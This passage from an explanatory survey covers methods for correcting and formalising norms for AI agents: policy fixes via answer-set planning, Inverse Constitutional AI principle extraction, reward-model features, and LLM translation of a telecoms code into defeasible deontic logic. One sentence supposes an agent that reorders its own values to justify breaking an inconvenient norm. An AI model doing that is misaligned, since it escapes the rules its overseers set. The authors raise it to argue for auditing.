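The improvement at 1–2 metres is much less dependable. It occurred because the network treated a pedestrian at 1 metre as similar to one on the crossing, which lowered the permission to enter to about 0.5, right at the threshold. The 29 per cent figure has a standard deviation of 21 points across the seeds. An expert who wants drivers to stop for those pedestrians should write "closer than 3 metres" in the rule rather than rely on the network to generalise to them.

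An auditor can look up any entry of the relation, but a high number is ambiguous. Sulc points out that training may have tested the permission and found nothing against it, or may never have tested it. The training signal also doesn't show when a written rule is wrong or incomplete. Seriality is also an assumption, and it leaves no room for norm conflicts. If every available move breaks some norm, the requirement still pushes the network to classify one of them as permitted.

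The network in this experiment only judges drivers. Improving it gives an auditor a better model of the norm, but won't stop a car from driving over the crossing unless something acts on the network's judgement.

### Overriding the next few actions

Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, change what the agent does and leave its training untouched. They have in mind norms that appear after training, such as a duty for a self-driving car to overtake cyclists at a considerate speed. Their program computes a policy fix, a replacement policy π′ that minimises the total penalty for violations in the worst case:

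minimise, over π′, the maximum over σ of Σ p(s)

Here σ is any course of events that could follow if the agent adopts π′ now, and the sum adds the penalties p(s) of the states σ passes through. If several policies have the same worst case, the program chooses the one closest to the agent's own ranking of actions, which keeps the change as small as compliance allows.

Planning for the whole future this way would take too long, so the program plans only k steps ahead, carries out one or two of them and plans again. The normative supervisor described earlier, which uses a theorem prover to check each move, corresponds to planning one step ahead. Suppose a conveyor belt in the delivery robot's building ends inside the private room. Boarding the belt breaks no norm, so checking only single moves would let the robot board and end up in the room one step later, while planning two steps ahead would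 rule out boarding.

The planner is an answer-set program, which a person has to write. One part proposes sequences of actions, and another checks that each sequence would avoid violations whatever happens around the agent, such as wherever a ghost or a passer-by moves. The program covers only what its author has modelled, so for the delivery robot someone would have to describe how doors, lifts and people behave. It also needs the agent's ranking of the available actions, which Q-learning provides.

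All the norms must be maintenance norms, which the agent has to comply with at every step. An example is "Stay out of the private room unless the alarm is sounding." The duty to report before the next delivery isn't a maintenance norm as written, since a robot that hasn't reported yet has done nothing wrong. A programmer could express this duty as one by adding a fact "report owed" to the model and forbidding deliveries while it is true. Delivering a parcel by noon is harder to plan for, because the deadline is usually well beyond the next k steps.

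A strict policy fix, which rules out every violation, doesn't always exist, and an agent without one would have no policy to follow. In their experiments, Adam and Eiter therefore used a version that subtracts high penalties from the expected reward. In the game Gardener, an agent crosses a grid to a target and kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. The frogs move at random. The agent had learned to reach the target quickly, and the new norm was not to kill. The next table shows averages for 100-by-100 grids with 250 plants and 250 frogs. The planner considers only the cells within the given radius.

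| Radius | Steps planned | Plants killed | Frogs killed | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | – | 4.00 | 2.80 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 6.53 |

Planning four steps ahead instead of one cut deaths from 3.26 to 1.74 per game. Beyond four steps, computing time rose steeply for little or no gain, and with the largest settings the program also needed almost a minute to start. Executing two steps of each plan before replanning halved the time per step without making compliance much worse.

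In Pac-Man, planning a single step ahead prevents most violations. On the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent without planning ate 2.28 ghosts per game and won 81 per cent of games. Under the vegan norm, planning one step ahead with a radius of 3 reduced ghosts eaten to 0.07 per game, but wins fell to 76 per cent. Planning six steps ahead with a radius of 5 reduced ghosts eaten to 0.03 per game and raised wins to 88 per cent. Planning took no more than 54 milliseconds on average, fast enough for the game.

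Policies that weren't learned can be corrected too. Adam and Eiter corrected a network router that discards whichever item has gone unused for longest. The new norms prohibited keeping news items for more than 10 time steps and discarding government content less than 20 steps old. In one scenario, violations of the first norm fell from 504 to 52 and violations of the second from 20 to none. In another, the router broke the second norm 88 times with the correction and 95 times without it. So much government content arrived that the router's memory filled up, and no plan could have kept all of it.

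Adam and Eiter present policy fixes as a stopgap until a new policy has been trained. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) go on to teach norms to deep reinforcement learning agents. Lopez-Miguel explains in the description of a 2026 talk that the method uses reinforcement learning from demonstrations to put written rules into a neural policy. The trained agent needs no planner, but nobody can read the rules in its weights.

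The talk also covers the opposite direction, from the network to rules. A program extracts rules from a trained policy, generalises them using domain knowledge, and enforces the generalised rules to see which improve performance. If a rule does, the policy had not fully learned it. Suppose the delivery robot avoids wet floors only in the lobby. If enforcing "avoid wet floors everywhere" raises its score, the robot had learned only part of a useful rule. The rule against entering the private room would be a poor candidate for this test if performance means reward, because deliveries take the robot longer when it stays out.

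### Who corrects, and what else changes

The methods require different expertise from the person making the correction. A building manager could label runs, since this takes no knowledge of logic. Writing a rule for a permission network takes an expert who knows what the demonstrations lack, and fixing a policy takes a programmer who can also model the surroundings.

| Method | What a person supplies | What changes | Retraining |
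|---|---|---|---|
| Norm revision | Labels for whole runs | The text of the norm | Only for agents that don't read their norms |
| Permission network | A written rule | Judgements about the case in the rule and similar ones | The network that judges, but not the drivers |
| Policy fix | A norm and a model of the surroundings | The agent's next few actions | None |
| OFTEN-DeepRL | Written rules | The agent's network | Yes |

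Suppose the managers withdraw the fire-alarm exception. With a policy fix, a programmer deletes the exception, and the next plan keeps the robot out during alarms. The fix leaves the learned policy unchanged, so restoring the exception is just as easy. An agent trained with restraining bolts and tuned penalties would need retraining, according to AIhub.

With norm revision, the managers could delete the exception by hand, but the next revision might bring it back, because the old records contain runs they labelled good in which the robot entered the room during an alarm. To prevent that, they would have to relabel or discard those runs. In a permission network, adding or lifting a fixed prohibition takes effect at once. But training has also spread the old rule to similar situations, and that influence stays until someone retrains the network.

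Some side effects are also easier to notice than others. A revised norm may forbid good runs that the old one allowed, and anyone with the labelled data can count them. A policy fix may send the robot on detours, which can be detected from its delivery times. Changes in the permission network's output for neighbouring situations are harder to spot because they vary from one training run to the next.

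### Norms in a community that changes

In all these cases, someone has already decided that the norm or the behaviour needs correcting. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, ask how a community of people and their software agents could notice that need itself. They define equilibrium as a state in which the norms match what members value. It can break down when members join or leave, their values shift, or circumstances change, for example when a vaccination requirement stays in force after the pandemic it was meant for.

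Counting violations isn't enough to detect such a mismatch, because fear of a penalty may lead people to obey a norm they reject. Ajmeri and colleagues want to combine several signals, including patterns of violations, open disputes about a norm and whether people think it is enforced fairly. They also suggest that members could test a norm's limits through small, low-risk violations and give their reasons. An auditor would need those reasons to distinguish a violation meant as a protest from a malfunction.

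The signals would feed into indices of misalignment for individuals, groups and the whole system. Once values have changed past some tipping point, the organisation should revise its norms. It would identify the norms responsible for the misalignment, generate alternatives and let members deliberate before choosing one. Data-driven revision lacks this deliberation, since whoever labels the runs has already decided what counts as good.

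Ajmeri and colleagues argue that agents' values should sometimes adapt too, because if only the norms adapt, an organisation may end up following passing or eccentric demands. They want agents to reconsider how they rank their values when they repeatedly find no course of action that satisfies both values and norms, and to consult the people they represent where necessary. They also demand that others be able to audit these changes, which matters a great deal because an agent that can reorder its own values could also justify breaking an inconvenient norm.

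The speed of change also matters, because norms that change too slowly lose their relevance and those that change too quickly leave people and agents unable to coordinate. Ajmeri and colleagues propose using control theory and simulations to study safe rates of change, but their paper is a research agenda without experiments. Nobody yet knows where the tipping points lie or whether a single index can fairly reflect a minority's values.

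## Rules that language models write from preference data and legal text

Someone has to write a norm down before anyone can revise it or enforce it with a planner. Organisations often already have material to draw on. A company that trains a chatbot may hold thousands of human judgements about which of two answers is better, and a telecoms firm has to follow a code of conduct written in ordinary English. Researchers now use language models to turn both kinds of material into explicit rules.

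### From comparisons to principles

Many developers train chatbots on comparisons, in which people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. If people keep rejecting rude answers, the chatbot learns to avoid rudeness, but it stores no rule that a person could read. The comparisons are little help in finding the rule, because they record which answer people chose but not why.

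Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, extract written principles from such comparisons. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for a short list of principles with which a language model can best reproduce them. It has four main stages:

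1. Propose. A language model sees one comparison and its winner, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group. Many suggestions are nearly identical, so a program clusters them by meaning and keeps one from each cluster at random.
3. Test. For every comparison, a language model decides whether each principle favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant.
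4. Keep the best. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the judgements, and those relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top few.

The 10 per cent threshold is meant to remove principles that are too specific, but it can also remove useful principles about rare exceptions. Suppose the delivery robot's owners compare 100 pairs of trips, and the fire alarm is sounding in 6 of them. A principle about alarms would be relevant to only 6 per cent of the pairs, so the program would drop it even if it was right all six times. ARIA, which builds graphs of arguments, can learn an exception from a single case. Designers can lower the threshold, but they will then keep more principles that reflect chance patterns in the data.

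### How well the principles reproduce people's judgements

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. They extracted principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the human judges about as often with the principles as without them. This is weak evidence for the principles, since a model whose judgments already match people's can score well without them.

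The researchers therefore also reversed every judgement, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. Without principles, GPT-4o's choices matched 27 per cent of the reversed judgements. With principles extracted from other reversed judgements, they matched 66 per cent. On the full dataset, split into halves, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent. Given the same principles, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance, so their effect depended on the model.

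Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, examined this dependence with six newer and older models on three datasets. They point out that a list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. In the original method, a language model reads the whole list and settles conflicts in its own way. They replaced this step with simple procedures that anyone can follow. They also tried a refinement, ICAI+, which drops weak candidate principles early and has a language model rewrite middling ones based on where they succeeded and failed. The table shows the average percentage of held-out judgements that each combination reproduced, where guessing would give 50.

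| How the principles' votes are combined | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| The most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

About a third of the judgements remain unexplained even in the best case. Part of that third may be unavoidable because people disagree. A bigger problem for an auditor is that the language model and the majority vote, given the same principles, reached the same verdict on only 73 per cent of comparisons. Refinement raised agreement to 78 per cent.

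Such a difference can change how the delivery robot's trips are ranked. Suppose its owners' comparisons yield three principles: prefer trips that avoid the private room, prefer faster trips, and prefer trips that keep the wheels clean. One trip crosses the room and arrives early with clean wheels. The other goes through the muddy yard and arrives late. The trip through the room wins a majority vote by two to one, but the trip through the yard wins if the principle about the room is the most accurate and decides alone. The list doesn't include the rule for combining the principles, which determines whether the room is off limits here. The list also contains no prohibition, because each principle only ranks two options, and one trip still wins even if both cross the room.

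A decision tree would at least show how the principles combine, but it has to be very large to represent a majority vote. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree for the majority of d principles needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points. For 29 principles, that means at least 16,384, while a fixed order of priority needs only 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to resemble a priority list, even if people's judgements don't follow one.

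Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models agreed that an original principle was relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured in 72 per cent of cases. A single model asked repeatedly agreed with itself in 81 per cent, so inconsistency within each model explains only part of the disagreement.

### Predicting the data and explaining the model

Suppose people nearly always prefer answers that cite a source, and those answers are nearly always longer than the alternatives. The rules "prefer the answer with a source" and "prefer the longer answer" would reproduce the judgements about equally well, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons could learn either one. An extracted principle describes a pattern in the data, but the trained model may rely on a different pattern that usually gives the same result.

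An auditor could test whether a reward model favours length or sources by giving it a long answer without a source and a short one with a source, much as Naderi et al. varied a Crafter agent's inventory. Nobody seems to have published such a test for principles extracted by Inverse Constitutional AI. Findeis et al. and Clifford et al. compare the principles with human judgements, not with the behaviour of a model trained on them. Clifford et al. suggest using the principles before training to find comparisons that a person should review. If the verdict on a comparison changes when someone swaps the procedure or the model that applies the principles, the principles haven't settled what a model should learn from it.

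Other researchers start from the reward model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o labels each feature after reading the passages that activate it. One feature corresponds to calculation and programming, another to privacy, respect and responsible communication. The researchers then sort the features by whether their activity rises or falls with human approval. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a preference model built on a small selection of such features. For a test of truthfulness, the ten most prominent features include "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

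Compared with principles extracted from the data, these features are closer to what a model computes with. But GPT-4o's label is a guess about what a feature means, and a correlation with human approval doesn't show how much the feature contributes to a score. Changing the feature and recording the new score would be a better test. The label also names only a topic, so an auditor can't tell from "joking" whether the model penalises all jokes or only jokes in answers to serious questions.

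### Translating a telecoms code

A norm already written in ordinary English doesn't have to be inferred from choices, but turning it into formal rules is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal figures of four to five pages a day for an experienced coder. It adds that this rate agrees with the experiments in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues), in which participants encoded fragments of legal text.

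Horner and colleagues had language models translate part of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into defeasible deontic logic, the notation that Pac-Man's supervisor uses. The text sets out how companies must handle complaints. One model split it into short passages, because articles can run to five pages and models overlook details in long texts. Another model received a passage with three worked examples. It had to name the basic facts, set out the if-then structure, identify what was obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and write the rules.

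The test passages correspond to 52 rules written by experts. The table shows how many of each model's rules had the same conclusion as an expert rule, and how many also had the same conditions.

| Method | Rules written | Same conclusion | Same conclusion and conditions | Share of expert rules fully matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 44 | 36 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 42 | 32 | 62% |
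| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 44 other passages | 45 | 41 | 36 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all passages at once | 31 | 27 | 23 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1, facts first and rules second | 44 | 36 | 27 | 52% |

In this comparison, the models always marked obligations, prohibitions and permissions correctly, but they handled conditions less accurately. Giving a model all the passages at once also made it merge facts that needed separate rules.

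The scoring lets each expert rule match only one of the model's rules, so a model that correctly splits a rule into several loses marks. Models also lost marks for including a group that the experts had left out. One passage gives the same right to customers who are unhappy with the timetable and to those who want urgent treatment, but the experts had encoded only the first group.

Experts also disagree with one another. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into rules. Only about 3 per cent of their rules matched in meaning when they worked independently, and 26 to 53 per cent matched after they had agreed on a vocabulary. A match rate of 69 per cent therefore measures agreement with one reading of the code, which another expert might dispute.

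### An exception translated by hand

Suppose the delivery robot's building has this rule: "A robot must not enter the private room. It may enter while the fire alarm is sounding, unless the alarm is only a test." In the notation of Horner and colleagues, where [F] means forbidden and [P] permitted, it becomes

r1: robot(X) ⇒ [F] enterRoom(X)

r2: robot(X), alarm ⇒ [P] enterRoom(X)

r3: robot(X), alarm, test ⇒ [F] enterRoom(X)

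r2 > r1, r3 > r2

The last line ranks the exception above the prohibition, and the exception to the exception above both. The next table shows which conclusions follow with and without that line.

| Situation | With the ranking | Without the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Real alarm | Permitted | Neither forbidden nor explicitly permitted |
| Alarm test | Forbidden | Neither forbidden nor explicitly permitted |

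Leaving out the ranking does little harm during a real alarm, because the two opposing rules block each other and the prohibition lapses anyway. During a test, however, nothing keeps the robot out. Horner and colleagues had their models write rules but no rankings, because the code rarely called for them, and they leave rankings to future work. *LOGicalThought* (2025) prompts a language model to label its rules and declare which one overrides which, so that a solver can apply the exceptions. The program in *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee et al., 2026) translates institutional policies into machine-checkable rules and records overrides as annotations, but leaves it to other software to reason with them.

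The translator also has to decide what the two sentences leave open. If the alarm stops while the robot is inside, a rule about entering lets it stay, but it immediately breaks a rule about being in the room. Someone has to ask the building manager which rule was meant.

### Lost exceptions and broken references

One clause of the telecoms code allows a company to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with one of three other clauses. A model translated this into four permissions and left out the general prohibition. Each permission was correct, but the resulting rules did not forbid closing a complaint when none of the four conditions was met.

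Another translation included the prohibition but repeated all four exceptions among its conditions. Horner and colleagues count this as an error because the permissions already cover those cases. The translation gives the right answers for now, but anyone who adds a fifth permission would have to edit the prohibition too.

Errors in handling cross-references were less visible. For "complied with clause (c)", the models created a suitable fact, but their translation of clause (c) contained no rule that established it, so the permission that depended on it could never apply. The models also named the same fact differently across passages, for example `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`, which a theorem prover treats as unrelated. When the researchers supplied a list of earlier names, the models reused them more often, but frequently in the wrong places.

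Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied exceptions on a larger scale in *From Statute to Control Flow*. Their benchmark, NormBench, has 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, American tax law, European data protection law and company policies. A model must produce a tree that shows which clause overrides which, with every part linked to words in the source. The general rule must explicitly exclude the cases its exceptions cover, so a missing exception shows up as an error in the tree.

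Models from late 2025 were better at finding the relevant words than at connecting them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and spurious items, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.45 for the pieces of the tree and 0.25 for the links between them. GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 for links in passages without exceptions, 0.18 with a single exception and 0.07 with exceptions to exceptions, such as the alarm test. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to nesting rather than length, since it persisted when they compared passages of similar length. Newer models may well do better, but this type of error matters for auditing because a tree can quote the law accurately and still attach "unless" to the wrong clause, which an auditor who checks only the quotations won't notice.

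Translation between human languages caused similar errors. Chen and colleagues gave models 500 Chinese provisions and their official English translations. Each provision and its translation should produce the same tree, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged only 0.38 on a measure of whether the two trees had the same structure. In some cases, a Chinese proviso that clearly belonged to one exception had become a separate condition in English.

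People found the task hard too. Before discussing their differences, the legally trained annotators agreed on the exact arrangement of exceptions in 66 per cent of cases.

### Applying the rules to a case

A correct rule still has to be applied to the facts. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about American taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. A model receives the rules and the facts of a case, then either answers directly or translates both into Prolog, a logic programming language, and lets a solver work out the answer. The table shows scores out of 100 for two models on the hardest problems. For yes-or-no questions, the score averages performance on the two answers.

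| Problem | o3, direct | o3, Prolog with examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 37.8 | 90.8 | 6.2 | 85.8 |
| Housing law, yes or no | 20.8 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 42.9 |
| Tax owed | 33.5 | 15.2 | 41.2 | 21.6 |
| Tax law, yes or no | 59.5 | 29.5 | 70.0 | 28.7 |

Formal translation raised scores a great deal on the baggage-fee problems but lowered them on the tax problems. Some scores have margins of error of almost 20 points. The researchers chose these problems because they were hard, so the scores understate how well the models do on ordinary cases. The models also date from 2025.

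Dou and colleagues looked at problems that three OpenAI models failed on every attempt, and found that the type of error depended on the subject. In housing law, more than 90 per cent of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. When calculating tax owed, the models most often chose the right rule but encoded the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. With baggage fees, they mostly got the arithmetic wrong. A Prolog program that won't run alerts the user to a problem, which a wrong direct answer doesn't, but many of the faulty programs ran and returned a wrong answer.

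*Confidently Wrong* (2026) documents similar failures with chains of exceptions and also recommends a solver. A language model writes the rules, software compiles them into constraints, and the solver works out which exceptions apply. The solver can't supply an exception that the language model left out, but a person can check the rules for missing exceptions.

An auditor must know which cases to inspect, even when a norm is simple. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a well-known psychological test to see whether language models know this. If a guard must unlock the door when it is sunny, someone looking for violations should check what the guard did on a sunny day and what the weather was when the guard left instead of unlocking the door. In one example, four of nine open models chose to check the guard who had unlocked the door, who can't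 have broken the rule. The example was included to illustrate errors, so it doesn't show how common they are.

### Ordinary language or formal rules

The manager of the delivery building could write that robots must respect people's privacy. This rule covers a glass-walled meeting room and a medical letter left on a printer, although the manager thought of neither. It also leaves room for judgement: a sensible reader would let a robot enter the private room to help someone who has collapsed, while the formal version forbids that until someone adds another exception. NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025) explains in its preface that laws work this way because their readers share background knowledge and professional experience. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave such open-ended standards out of their trees.

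But the effect of the sentence then depends on who or what interprets it. Clifford and colleagues found that even short principles led to different verdicts when another model or procedure applied them. If the manager changes "respect" to "protect", nobody can predict which trips the robot will now avoid. A language model may also resolve a conflict between privacy and an urgent delivery without flagging the conflict.

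With formal rules, anyone who runs the same prover on the same facts gets the same answer. Software can also check the rules for pairs that reach opposite conclusions with no ranking between them, and for conditions that no rule or sensor ever establishes. The second check would have caught the broken references in the telecoms code.

The drawback is that someone has to define every term, and experts can do this differently, as the three copyright coders did. Someone must also judge whether a term applies to a case. In a paper in the NLL2FR proceedings, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh had language models identify legally relevant facts in generated case descriptions. The models did well on concrete facts and worse on those that depended on context. "Alarm sounding" is easy to check, but "the robot was needed inside" would be as difficult to apply as the original sentence.

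Formal rules seem worth the effort for prohibitions with clear terms and serious consequences, and ordinary language suits the cases that nobody can list. It is possible to keep both if each formal rule points to the words it came from, as in the trees of Chen and colleagues. Those trees also flag a passage as ambiguous when its wording doesn't settle which clause prevails, and the manager could send such passages to a person. But the two versions can stop matching. If the manager deletes "unless the alarm is only a test" from the sentence and nobody deletes r3, the robot will still stay out during tests. Running both versions on a fixed list of situations after every edit would expose the difference.
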